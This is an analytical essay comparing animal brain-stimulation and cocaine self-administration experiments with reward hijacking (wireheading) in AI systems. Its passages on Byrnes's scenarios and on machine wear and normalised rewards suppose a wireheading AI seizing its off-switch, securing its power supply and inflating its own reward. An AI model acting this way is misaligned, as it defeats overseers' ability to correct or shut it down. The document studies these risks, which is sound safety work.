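The longest record comes from Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer's *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation* (1964). One of their rats averaged 29.2 presses a minute over 20 days, or about 840,000 presses in all, and showed no sign of stopping. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, so it must have taken breaks to drink, and almost certainly to eat and sleep as well. It must therefore have pressed faster than the average when it was at the lever. This is a single animal, but it shows that a rat can have nearly three weeks of stimulation without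 losing interest.

Rats do limit the strength of the current when they can. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that delivered the same brief stimulation. One lever also raised the current slightly for later presses, and the other lowered it. By switching between levers, the rats kept the current within fairly narrow bounds, one for four hours and the other for six. They didn't want the stimulation to get too strong, but they didn't stop wanting it. They may have avoided stronger currents because these spread to neighbouring cells whose stimulation is unpleasant, which is how Olds explained a dip in pressing at some hypothalamic sites.

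### Why rats wait between doses of cocaine

Each press in Olds's box delivered at most half a second of current. But a dose of cocaine stays in the body for many minutes and adds to what remains of earlier doses, so a rat that injects itself can build up a large amount of the drug.

Rats with access to cocaine for a few hours a day space their injections regularly, although longer access can lead to escalating intake. In *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* (Tsibulsky and Norman, 2022), six rats injected themselves through a tube in a vein, with one press for each dose. In a representative session, the rat waited an average of 71 seconds between doses of about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When each dose was forty times as large, it waited 1,113 seconds (more than 18 minutes). *The ascending limb of the cocaine unit dose–response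 function in rats* (Desai, Tron Esqueda and Norman, 2023) reports the same regular spacing, and longer waits after larger doses, in five rats.

Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman, pharmacologists at the University of Cincinnati, explain the waits by a satiety threshold. This is a level of cocaine in the body above which a rat is unlikely to take more. When the level falls to the threshold, the rat presses, the new dose pushes the level back up, and the rat waits for it to fall again. If the body removes half of the remaining cocaine in each half-life, the wait is:

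interval = half-life × log₂(1 + dose ÷ threshold)

Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, estimated an average threshold of 1.7 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram and a half-life of 8.2 minutes. If a rat takes a dose of 1.7 when its level has just fallen to the threshold, the level doubles to 3.4 and takes one half-life, 8.2 minutes, to fall back. A dose of 0.5 raises the level only to 2.2, and it returns to the threshold in about 3 minutes. The larger dose contains 3.4 times as much cocaine but lengthens the wait only 2.7 times, because the body removes more cocaine per minute when more is present.

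Near the threshold, the body eliminates about 2 micrograms of cocaine per kilogram every second. The model also predicts that if a pump supplied the drug at that rate, the level would stay just above the threshold and the rat would have no reason to press. Tsibulsky and Norman ran such an infusion, and the rats gave themselves no cocaine while it lasted.

In Tsibulsky and Norman's later experiments, after the drug supply ended, the rats pressed the lever vigorously as the drug level dropped below the threshold. They kept pressing until the level reached a second, much lower threshold, then almost completely stopped. After being trained to make long runs of presses for each dose, they averaged 333 unrewarded presses before giving up. *Dramatic increase in lever-pressing activity in rats after training* reports that the training made the rats press much faster but didn't lengthen the period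 of unrewarded pressing, which fits the idea that the falling drug level determines when they stop.

A rat can therefore stop pressing because it has plenty of cocaine in its body or because it has almost none. In the first case it starts again once the level falls, but in the second it can stop for much longer. When Desai and colleagues required fifty presses for each small dose, the level often fell so far between injections that the rats stopped pressing. A free injection typically got them pressing again.

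### Is the waiting really satiation?

The equation predicts when a rat will press the lever without any term for wanting or liking, which Tsibulsky and Norman regard as a strength. But the name "satiety threshold" can suggest that the rat waits because it has had enough, and the experiments don't establish that. A rat might wait because another dose would be worth little to it, because more cocaine would feel unpleasant, or because the drug makes it too agitated to use the lever. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what limits how often rats take the drug.

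The apparatus ignored presses during each injection and for at least five seconds, but that hardly explains 18-minute waits, since the longest injections took only about 40 seconds. It also seems unlikely that the drug left the rats unable to press, because the pump in the infusion experiment aimed to hold cocaine only slightly above a level at which rats press readily. Discomfort is harder to rule out. A rat that found higher levels unpleasant would also wait for the drug to clear, and would leave the lever alone while a pump kept the level up.

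The work needed for a dose may also matter. With doses of about 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, Desai's rats injected themselves at a calculated drug level of 6.1 micromoles per kilogram when a dose took one press, but at 4.5 when it took fifty. The fifty presses took at most about 1.8 minutes, during which the level would have fallen from 6.1 to only a little over 5. The rats therefore seem to have waited longer to start pressing when a dose took more presses, which would be surprising if the threshold alone decided when they began.

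A better test of satiation would measure what a rat will give up for another dose at different times after the last one. If it would work hard for more cocaine a minute after an injection, then something other than a fall in the drug's value must be stopping it from pressing the lever. Satiation would be the more natural explanation if the rat would work only once the drug level in its body had dropped.

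### What satiation leaves unexplained

Satiation can't explain why rats with hypothalamic electrodes failed to secure their supply of current, because these rats kept pressing the lever and showed no satiation. The rat with the septal electrode did slow down, so satiation may account for some of its inactivity. But Olds's records cover only a day or two, and stimulation at the same site remained rewarding in daily sessions for months.

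With cocaine, satiation is at least a plausible cause of the pauses, but an animal that doesn't want another dose now may still want one later. People who have just finished lunch don't want a second one, but they still buy food for dinner. The rat that waited 18 minutes between large doses had most of the session free. If it could have foreseen its next need and protected its supply, it would have had both a reason and the time to do so.

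The rats on the continuous infusion come closest to the idle wirehead in the self-limiting view. They left the lever alone because they had a steady supply, but an experimenter was running the pump, and the effect lasted only as long as the infusion.

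## Does exhaustion or intoxication keep hijacked animals passive?

An animal that still wants its reward may be too tired to work for it, or too intoxicated to think about anything else. These explanations lead to different predictions, though popular accounts of wireheading often fail to distinguish them. A tired animal should return to the lever after resting. If the animal is intoxicated, its thinking should be impaired while it receives the reward and recover when the reward stops.

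### Sleep interrupts the pressing

The rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus that pressed for 26 hours, slept and then started again probably stopped because it needed sleep. The need for sleep builds up over a day, whereas muscles tire within minutes or hours and should have slowed the rat well before it stopped. Olds began the session at noon and kept the room dark from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., so the rat worked through the night and fell asleep at about two the next afternoon, when rats, being nocturnal, are normally asleep.

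Reward can keep animals awake, but they still make up the lost sleep later. Oonk (2015), in *The effects of sleep loss in animals*, kept some animals awake for six hours by letting them stimulate their own brains. Others received rewarding stimulation they didn't control, and gentle handling kept a third group awake. All three groups later slept more than usual, by similar amounts. But the slow brain waves that usually grow stronger after sleep loss increased less in the animals that had controlled their own stimulation, which may have needed less deep sleep.

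According to *Neural Mechanisms of Circadian Regulation of Natural and Drug Reward*, monkeys with cocaine available around the clock take it rapidly and erratically, day and night, until they are exhausted, then stop to sleep and eat. Cocaine keeps animals awake, so it causes some of the exhaustion that interrupts its use.

A tired animal may take less of a reward without valuing it less. In *Chronic Sleep Deprivation Blocks Voluntary Morphine Consumption but Not Conditioned Place Preference*, Eacret, Lemchi and colleagues (2022) found that sleep-deprived mice stopped choosing to drink morphine but still preferred a place where they had previously received it.

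Fatigue explains the breaks in self-stimulation quite well, but it doesn't explain what the animals do between breaks. A rat that presses a lever more than 50,000 times before it sleeps has plenty of energy, so tiredness can't be the reason it does nothing but press the lever during its first hour.

### Byrnes's two stories

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI designs, set out the intoxication explanation in *AGI and Wireheading*, a 2020 discussion on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases AI on theories of the brain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of abilities that people have. Byrnes thought that a wireheading AGI might or might not be dangerous, and he described a scenario for each possibility.

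In the optimistic story, the machine is like a person on an intense drug high, too overwhelmed with pleasure to think straight. Byrnes suggests that the brain's dopamine-based reward system also takes part in ordinary thinking, so a flood of dopamine interferes with thought. If an AGI had the same property, it would barely be thinking while it wireheaded, and somebody could easily turn it off.

In the pessimistic story, the machine thinks equally well at any level of reward, either because its designers intended this or as a side effect of another design choice. It would then presumably be willing and able to take control of its off-switch so that nobody could end its reward.

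Byrnes describes two men whose only goal is to understand the brain. One obsessively reads neuroscience without stopping to eat, drink or sleep, and dies a couple of days later. The other is cold and calculating. He eats and sleeps well because good health helps him pursue the goal, and he charms investors and steals secrets from private research programmes. Byrnes thinks an AGI with a single all-consuming goal could turn out like either man, depending on its architecture and training.

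The obsessive is much like a rat with a hypothalamic electrode. The calculating man's muscles tire just as quickly, and he needs just as much sleep, but unlike the obsessive, he can plan around his fatigue. Fatigue alone would therefore not make a capable agent harmless.

The optimistic view that intoxication keeps hijacked animals passive also faces a difficulty in any experiment that uses a lever. A rat too stupefied to press gets no more current, so it soon recovers. Only a reward that leaves the animal fairly alert can keep it pressing thousands of times an hour. A machine that had permanently set its reward to the maximum would not need to keep pressing anything, so it could in principle remain incapacitated. We can learn little about that case from lever experiments.

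### Does a flood of dopamine stop thought?

When a reward is better than expected, dopamine cells fire in a burst that helps the animal learn which actions led to the reward. Dopamine also affects how hard an animal will work and helps it start moving. People with Parkinson's disease, which kills many of the cells that supply dopamine, have difficulty starting to move.

A flood of dopamine might therefore disturb learning, motivation and movement together. It could reinforce whatever the animal was doing, make it work frantically and set off repetitive movements. Byrnes's premise also has some support, because too much dopamine, like too little, impairs working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. But these effects suggest that the animal would be busy and distractible more than drowsy.

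Because dopamine has several roles, it can be hard to tell why a drug changes an animal's behaviour. Olds tried to separate two possible explanations using chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug eliminated pedal pressing at every current he tested in a rat with an electrode low in the posterior hypothalamus, but it had very little effect when the electrode was in the anterior hypothalamus. The rats with anterior electrodes could evidently still work the pedal, so Olds concluded that the drug hadn't simply made movement impossible.

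A flood of dopamine may not be the main reason electrical stimulation is rewarding. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* describes experiments with a drug that slows the removal of dopamine. When the reward was light that stimulated dopamine cells directly, the drug changed how animals responded both to the strength of the reward and to what they had to give up for it. When the reward was current in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, the drug changed only their response to what they had to give up. Researchers have therefore proposed that the current and the dopamine cells act through partly separate pathways, which would make Olds's most persistent rats a doubtful model of a dopamine high.

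Drugs provide a simpler test. Opioids such as heroin and stimulants such as cocaine both raise dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in reward and movement. Yet a large dose of heroin makes people drowsy, while cocaine makes them alert and restless. The drowsiness must therefore come largely from opioids' other effects on the brain, so it is poor evidence that intense reward stops an agent from thinking. Heavy cocaine use can damage judgement, but the user may become agitated and suspicious rather than passive.

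The patient with the brain stimulator was not a helpless wirehead either, since she could still tamper with the device. In people too, the experience depends on which part of the brain is stimulated. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* reports that in other patients, stimulation at some sites produced "extreme euphoria", while stimulation at other sites relieved pain and gave a feeling of well-being.

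### Animals that learn for hijacked reward

Rats learned a maze almost as quickly for brain stimulation as for food, which suggests that hijacked reward doesn't badly disrupt thought. Olds trained one group of hungry rats to run the maze for stimulation and another to run it for food. The stimulation group's first run of each day averaged over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four, and the group ended up running as fast as the food group. The first run came before any stimulation that day, so it shows only that the rats remembered the maze. But they also found their way on later runs, when they had just received stimulation.

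In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave 13 rats a choice between two levers that delivered brain stimulation at different frequencies. To start each trial, a rat had to poke its nose into an opening. Halfway through the session, the experimenters swapped the levers, so the rats had to learn again which was better. The rats preferred the higher frequency throughout the hour and on average completed more than 85 per cent of the 200 free choices. When the rewards were sugar pellets, the same rats reliably favoured the larger reward only in the first tenth of the session, and they completed very few trials after the first third.

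Other tasks give similar results. *A behavioral task for investigating action discovery, selection and switching* reports that seven rats working for brain stimulation took about 16 hours to complete a series of joystick tasks, while six working for food took about 17. The two groups were about equally accurate. In *Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens as behavioral reward in awake behaving monkeys*, Bichot, Heard and Desimone (2011) trained monkeys to search for a target in a visual display. The monkeys worked at least as well for stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, as they did for liquid when their access to water was restricted. Their performance improved and then levelled off as the current increased, so a stronger reward did not impair them within that range.

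Animals can also learn tasks when the reward is an opioid. In *Morphine Reward Promotes Cue-Sensitive Learning*, mice used a cue to choose the correct arm of a Y-shaped maze. Those rewarded with morphine learned at almost exactly the same rate as those rewarded with crisps.

These experiments count against the idea that any hijacked reward stops an animal from thinking, but they don't show what constant stimulation would do. McMurray's rats received half a second of stimulation per trial, then waited five seconds for the next, and got at most 240 bursts in an hour. Olds's most active rats gave themselves thousands. The nearest thing to a test of heavier use is a 48-hour session in which nine rats worked on a sensory discrimination. Rats with forebrain electrodes did worse than those with hypothalamic electrodes, and the results suggest that the effects of the current build up over time.

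Lack of sleep could also impair an animal that stimulates itself for a day or more. Oonk found that rats did worse on a test of sustained attention after 24 hours without sleep. Exhaustion and intoxication may therefore produce the same mistakes in a long session, but a machine could copy the animal's reward system without copying its need for sleep.

### What could intoxicate a machine?

In most reinforcement learning systems, reward is a number that a training program uses to update the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The policy doesn't usually receive this number as an input. Developers commonly train language models this way too, and there is usually no reward signal after training ends. A maximal reward therefore need not impair such a system's thinking.

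A common type of learner updates itself in proportion to an error:

error = reward + γ × (predicted return from the next step) − (predicted return from now)

Suppose the agent has hijacked its reward and gets 1 unit at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it learns to predict a return of 100. The prediction error is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, so the steady reward causes no further updates, and the agent keeps whatever abilities it had.

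A sudden jump in reward could do more harm. If the agent changed its reward from 1 to 1,000,000, the first error would be 999,999, and an update of that size could overwrite much of what it had learned. Engineers often cap rewards or limit the size of updates to prevent this. Without these limits, the agent might damage its policy, and the effect would be closer to a brain injury than to a drug high because it would remain after the reward returned to normal.

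Some agents receive their latest reward as an input, which helps them adapt to new tasks. A reward far outside the range they encountered in training could make them behave erratically, and they might recover when the reward fell. This is probably the closest machine equivalent of intoxication. It would not affect an agent that hijacked its reward but kept it within the usual range.

Byrnes's optimistic story fits best with a machine that also uses its reward signal to choose between its thoughts. If hijacking gave every thought the highest possible value, the machine would have no basis for choosing a plan to protect its off-switch over a plan to do nothing. But if hijacking raised only the reward and left the machine's predictions intact, the machine could still work out that being switched off would end the reward.

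A machine might also be harmless because it gained control of its reward before it had learned much. Byrnes expects that a "baby" AGI with easy access to its reward channel would try it immediately and do nothing else afterward. Such a machine might never learn enough to defend itself, even if reward did not affect its ability to think. He is unsure whether a mature AGI would choose to wirehead, but one that did would already know enough to defend itself.

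### Wear is not the same as fatigue

Machines don't need sleep, but their parts wear out and they use energy. Fatigue makes an animal rest, and rest relieves the fatigue. Being idle doesn't repair a machine's worn parts, and a flat battery has to be recharged from outside. A machine that can plan therefore has a reason to find spare parts or secure its power supply.

Suppose a machine receives 1 unit of reward per step and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this risk lowers its expected return from 100 to about 50, so preventing breakdowns would be worth about 50 units. With γ = 0.9, the risk lowers the return from 10 to about 9.2, so preventing breakdowns would be worth only about 0.8 units.

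Computing, like effort, lowers a machine's return only if a designer subtracts reward for it. A small deduction for every second of computation would discourage the machine from thinking at length about minor threats to its supply of reward. Without a deduction, the owners pay for the computing, and the machine has a reason to limit the expense only if they might switch it off to save money.

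## Does tolerance make hijacked animals quieter or more active?

Unlike fatigue, which passes after a rest, tolerance can build up over weeks of use. As a drug's effect weakens, an animal might lose interest in it and become quieter, or take more and become more active. Rats with long daily access to cocaine increase their intake.

### A counter-reaction that grows

In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory, which holds that a strong feeling triggers an opposite feeling that brings mood back towards normal. A drug first causes a pleasant reaction. The unpleasant counter-reaction starts later and lasts longer, so the user feels worse than normal once the drug wears off. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* describes a computer model of the theory. With repeated doses, the model's pleasant reaction stays the same, while the counter-reaction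 starts earlier, grows larger and fades more slowly. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes the pleasant reaction as weakening too. On either account, with repeated use the same dose gives less pleasure and the user feels worse after it wears off.

As an invented example, suppose a dose always produces a pleasant reaction of 10 units, while the counter-reaction grows from 2 units to 8. Suppose also that doubling the dose doubles the pleasant reaction, and that the size of the counter-reaction depends only on past use.

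| Exposure | Pleasant reaction | Counter-reaction | Mood on the drug | Mood as it wears off | Doses needed to reach +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 2 | +8 | −2 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 10 | 4 | +6 | −4 | 1.2 |
| 10th | 10 | 6 | +4 | −6 | 1.4 |
| 20th | 10 | 8 | +2 | −8 | 1.6 |

By the twentieth exposure, the user needs 60 per cent more of the drug to feel what the first dose provided.

In this example, mood always returns to zero if the user waits long enough. Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, argue that heavy use can also shift the set point, the level around which the body keeps a variable such as temperature or, here, how well the reward system works. If the next dose comes before the last counter-reaction has faded, some of that reaction carries over. With frequent use the remainder builds up, and the reward system settles at a new,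 worse level. Koob and Le Moal call this an allostatic state and suggest that the brain's stress systems help produce it.

Suppose the shift is 3 units. The user in the last row now reaches only −1 on the drug and falls to −11 as it wears off. The drug no longer lifts mood even to the old normal, but a dose at the worst point of withdrawal still improves mood by 10 units. A person could therefore keep working hard for a drug they no longer enjoy.

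### Longer access, more cocaine

In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob reported that rats with short daily sessions of cocaine kept their intake fairly steady, while rats with long sessions took more and more. In their follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, they first trained all the rats in one-hour sessions, with 250 micrograms of cocaine per injection. One group then moved to six hours a day and the other stayed at one. After the long-access rats had escalated, they took three times as much cocaine in their first hour as the short-access rats took in their only hour. Because both figures cover one hour, the difference reflects a change in the long-access rats, not simply their extra time with the drug.

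According to *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, rats that escalate their intake of cocaine, opiates or methamphetamine take more across the range of doses, which a change in sensitivity to the drug doesn't easily explain. If cocaine had simply become weaker for them, a larger dose should have made up for the loss. The increase across doses is one reason Ahmed and Koob thought the rats' set point had risen. In the satiety-threshold model, doubling the threshold would shorten the wait after a dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram from about 3 minutes to about 1.6.

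Later experiments used self-stimulation to measure an animal's reward threshold, which *Hypocretin-1 receptors regulate the reinforcing and reward-enhancing effects of cocaine* defines as the smallest current for which the animal will keep stimulating itself. Cocaine lowers this threshold while it is acting. Withdrawal raises it, so the animal needs more current before it will keep stimulating itself.

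*The dark side of emotion* describes experiments that used this measure in rats given one or six hours of daily access to cocaine. Reward thresholds climbed from session to session in the long-access rats but not in the short-access rats or controls. The threshold rose after each long session and had not returned to its starting level when the next began, much as Koob and Le Moal's account predicts. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it. Experiments with methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine gave similar results. The order of events supports the idea that a worsening baseline drives escalation but doesn't prove it, since long exposure to a drug could raise both the threshold and the intake through separate routes.

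Some evidence doesn't fit a simple account of tolerance. In *Escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ahmed, Lin and colleagues (2004) found that rats can escalate their cocaine intake without any change in how much dopamine the drug releases in the nucleus accumbens.

In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of tolerance in 37 genetically varied rats. The rats had ten two-hour sessions with cocaine, followed by six-hour sessions. At three points, the experimenters gave every rat the same infusion of cocaine and used video tracking to measure how far it moved. Between the first and last tests, 22 rats came to move less after the infusion, a sign of tolerance, and 14 came to move more. The two groups took similar amounts of cocaine throughout.

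A rat's behavior in the fifteen minutes before the lever appeared was a better predictor. Some rats kept putting their noses where the lever would come out. In the two-hour sessions, how often a rat did this had a correlation of 0.64 with how much cocaine it took in the first fifteen minutes. Rats that showed little interest at first took less cocaine early in the long sessions but caught up by the end. Ramborger and colleagues conclude that intake escalates because rats come to want the drug more, even if they don't enjoy it more.

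These results count against tolerance to cocaine's effect on movement as a cause of escalation. They are weaker evidence about tolerance to its rewarding effect, because a dose might give a rat less pleasure and still make it move as much as before. The two explanations could both be true, but neither implies that repeated use makes an animal more passive.

### Does electrical stimulation show tolerance?

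The rats in the best-known wireheading experiments received electrical current and no drug. Tolerance to the current should have made them press faster over time, or stop pressing at currents that used to satisfy them. Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes showed neither change and pressed at much the same rate from day to day. *Hypocretin-1 receptors* reports that thresholds for self-stimulation are remarkably consistent between sessions. Researchers can use the threshold to measure the effects of cocaine only because the stimulation itself hardly changes it.

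Tolerance does occur at some sites. In Hurtado, García and Puerto (2016), *Tolerance to repeated rewarding electrical stimulation of the insular cortex*, rats learned to prefer a place where they received stimulation of the insular cortex, a region folded beneath the brain's outer surface. Rats stimulated every day gradually lost some of their preference, while those stimulated every other day kept theirs. Increasing the current by 15 per cent restored the daily group's preference and made no difference to the other group's. The experimenters controlled the current, so the study doesn't show whether a tolerant rat would have worked harder for it. The results do suggest that a day's rest can be enough to prevent tolerance, as the opponent-process theory predicts.

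The patient with the brain stimulator often tampered with it to get a stronger current. She may have become tolerant, or she may have wanted more from the beginning, and we can't tell which from a single case history. Her electrode was also not in the insular cortex.

### A reason to look for more

Tolerance is therefore a poor explanation for the passivity of Olds's rats. The animals with hypothalamic electrodes showed little sign of it, and tolerance would have given them more reason to seek current, because each burst would have had less effect. The cocaine rats show that animals can seek more of a reward after repeated use. They worked only at the lever, but like Olds's rats, they had no way to protect the supply.

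A growing need has wider effects outside a cage. A heroin user who spends 50 pounds a day and comes to need 60 per cent more of the drug has to find 80 pounds a day. Withdrawal adds urgency, because the discomfort gets worse until the next dose. An addict who steals may be responding to both the higher cost and the withdrawal, and neither response requires much thought about the distant future.

This weakens the comparison between addicts and machines. A machine that receives 1 unit of reward per step, and values it as much on the millionth step as on the first, doesn't need more reward over time. It also has no deadline for the next dose, unless its designers have built in something like withdrawal. Writers who expect such a machine to seize resources can still argue, as Bostrom does, that it would have reason to protect a steady supply of reward from interruption. But they can't use the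 addict's restlessness as evidence that it would seize resources, because much of that restlessness may come from a body that has adapted to the drug.

### A surprise that learning can't remove

Computer models of addiction make it possible to separate tolerance from other reasons for seeking a drug. The most influential comes from the neuroscientist David Redish. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish starts from a learner driven by prediction errors, which stops learning once it predicts an ordinary reward correctly. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry the error in the brain. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that it adds an amount D to the error which no prediction can cancel:

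error = the larger of (ordinary error + D) and D

The error after a dose can then never fall below D, so the learner treats every dose as better than expected, however many it has had. In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. If the learner adjusts its predictions by a tenth of each error, every dose adds at least 0.0025 to the value of the situation that leads to the drug. After 400 doses, that value has risen by at least 1, as much as the drug's ordinary reward, and it keeps rising.

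The simulated addict could still choose a good enough alternative, but the more experience it had with the drug, the better the alternative had to be. Raising the cost of the drug also deterred the agent only about half as much as raising the cost of an ordinary reward. Redish points out that none of this required tolerance, so an agent can become increasingly attached to a reward whose effect stays the same.

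Redish doubted that values in a real brain could grow without limit, so he also tried a version in which dopamine loses 1 per cent of its effect with each dose. After 100 doses, it has about 37 per cent of its original effect. The simulated agent behaved in much the same way. In this version, something like tolerance limits the drug's value, because all the future surprises together can add only a finite amount to it. Tolerance has nearly the reverse role in Koob and Le Moal's theory.

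One of the model's predictions succeeded and another failed. Redish expected both the drug and a signal announcing it to release dopamine in experienced animals, and he cites an experiment in which rats showed both responses. He also predicted that cocaine would not show blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added, it usually learns little about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise. On Redish's account, cocaine is always a surprise, so an animal should learn about the tone even if the light already predicts cocaine. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) reports that a later experiment did find blocking with cocaine.

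Dezfouli and colleagues added a shifting baseline to the model. Their learner compares each reward with this baseline, normally its recent average reward, and counts only rewards above it as gains. Drug use slowly pushes the baseline above the true average, and it slowly returns as the learner receives ordinary rewards. If the average is 1 and drug use has raised the baseline by 0.5, an ordinary reward of 1.2 registers as a loss of 0.3, whereas a healthy learner would register a gain of 0.2.

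Unlike Redish's model, this one captures how long-term users get less from money, sex and other ordinary rewards. In the simulations, the drug's value rose at first, then fell after long use because the raised baseline applied to the drug too. The model can still reproduce animals' willingness to seek drugs despite punishment. It explains why a drug user would neglect other things, but not how they would secure a supply. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly that models based on prediction errors neglect the psychological and social reasons why people take drugs and are poor at predicting who will relapse.

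Redish's model of cocaine also poorly describes a machine that has rewritten its reward. If the machine sets its reward to a high number, that number is an ordinary reward, and the machine can learn to predict it perfectly. To reproduce the drug's effect, the machine would have to tamper with the calculation of its prediction error.

### A drug for a simulated snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) set out to apply Redish's model to a machine. Their agent played Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats a seed and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow faster, which would soon make it harder for the snake to avoid its own body.

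Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times on each of three versions of an 8-by-8 grid. A seed gave 20 points and one unit of growth. The fruit gave 30 points and four units of growth in one version, and 120 points and eight units in another. In the third, the comparison, it had no effect. Agents in the two drug versions ended with lower scores than those in the comparison, and ate slightly more fruit than seeds, though the difference was not significant.

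This is hard to interpret as addiction. The comparison agents had an easier game, since running into the fruit by accident did them no harm. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which addiction should be certain to appear, and wrote that the 120-point fruit met it. The condition requires the fruit's extra reward, measured in seeds and divided by the discount factor, to exceed the number of squares left to fill. The fruit doesn't meet this condition, because 5 ÷ 0.9 is about 5.6 and there were 60 squares left to fill.

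The discount factor may explain the agents' preference for fruit better than any analogy with drugs. Eight seeds make the snake grow as much as one fruit, but they bring 160 points and the fruit brings 120, so a patient player would prefer the seeds. But if the seeds are five moves apart, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values all eight at only about 48 points when it reaches the first, so the fruit is the better choice under its own discounting.

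The experiment also leaves out the defining feature of Redish's model, because the fruit is just a larger reward, which the snake can learn to predict. There is no tolerance either, because the fruit never loses its effect. The snake also doesn't interfere with its reward channel, so it is more like the boat that skidded in circles in CoastRunners than a wirehead.

### Rewards measured against a moving average

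Many machine learning systems have something that looks like tolerance. Engineers often normalise rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by a measure of how much they vary, because learning is more stable when rewards stay within a narrow range. Developers of language models often have a model write several answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model hijacked its reward so that every answer got the top score, all the differences would be zero and that part of the training would stop changing the model. The reward would have lost its effect, as a drug does with tolerance, but the model would have no deficit to make up and no reason to seek a larger reward.

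Normalisation of this kind is a training tool and needn't change what an agent prefers. On a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans. The ranking can change if designers make the agent care about the adjusted reward itself, using an average that moves with experience.

Suppose an agent has hijacked its reward and gets 1 unit at every step. It subtracts a running average from each reward, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward at every step. After a while the average is also 1, so the adjusted reward is 0. If the reward channel then loses power while the agent keeps running, the adjusted reward drops to −1, then recovers to −0.9, −0.81 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses about 9 units in total, compared with 100 if its reward were unadjusted. If the failure switched the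 agent off entirely, it would lose nothing, because its adjusted reward was already 0.

An agent that gets used to its reward in this way has less reason to guard a steady supply, but more reason to increase it. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan tested a related design by giving simulated agents a reward that depended partly on the agents' expectations and on how their results compared with a standard. These agents were less "happy" than agents with ordinary rewards but learned faster in many environments, partly because their dissatisfaction led them to explore.

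A hijacked machine could compensate for tolerance much more easily than an addict can. To keep its adjusted reward at 1, the agent in the example would have to raise its unadjusted reward by 0.1 at every step. A machine that can write its own reward only has to write a larger number, whereas a heroin user has to buy more heroin. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number the machine can store.

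## Do competing bodily needs pull animals away from hijacked reward?

A rat pressing a lever for current uses up energy and water that the current doesn't replace, so it grows hungrier and thirstier the longer it presses. Hunger and thirst are homeostatic drives, which grow as a bodily variable moves away from its set point and shrink as it returns. Even if the rat never has enough of the current and never becomes tolerant to it, one of these drives should eventually become strong enough to pull it away. If that is what stops animals from pressing, a machine without such drives might not stop at all.

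### Rats that gave up their only meal

The rats that pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation in 1954 did not starve. The story that they did began as a rumour, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021). In later experiments that gave rats little time to eat, however, some went without food for the stimulation.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested food-deprived rats that could press for food or for current. According to Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility*, rats with strong stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus gave up their only chance of the day to eat. Also in 1965, Spies made hungry rats choose between food and current. Only those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred the current even after long periods without food.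 Spies suggested that the current suppressed hunger by setting off the signals the brain normally receives after an animal has eaten.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested that suggestion with 16 rats. Each rat earned all its water in one 30-minute session a day, at 0.1 millilitres per lever press. Once its pressing was steady, the experimenters turned on a second lever on the opposite wall, which delivered 0.3 seconds of current, and left both levers working for four daily sessions. After a two-week break with free food and water, they repeated the test with food pellets.

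Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water less than half as often as before on all four days, with no increase from day to day. Eight rats met this standard. They ignored the water almost completely and later ignored the food too. The other eight kept pressing for both at steady rates. So no rat seems to have neglected water at first and then returned to it as its thirst grew. We would expect to see that return if a strong enough need overrides hijacked reward.

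The experimenters had also recorded the exact pattern of current that each rat gave itself. Later they replayed it while only the water or food lever worked. The rats received the same stimulation as before but no longer had to choose, and they pressed for water and food about as much as usual. So they had neglected food and water because they preferred to press for stimulation, not because the current made them feel full or too agitated to eat or drink.

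Electrode position strongly predicted which rats deprived themselves. Seven of the eight that did had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the other had one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells. None of the eight rats that didn't deprive themselves had an electrode in the bundle. Three of them had septal electrodes, as did the four most-cited rats of 1954, so those four would probably have kept eating too. The rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for the current before the competition began, so Rossi and Stutz couldn't tell whether the site itself mattered or only the strength of the reward.

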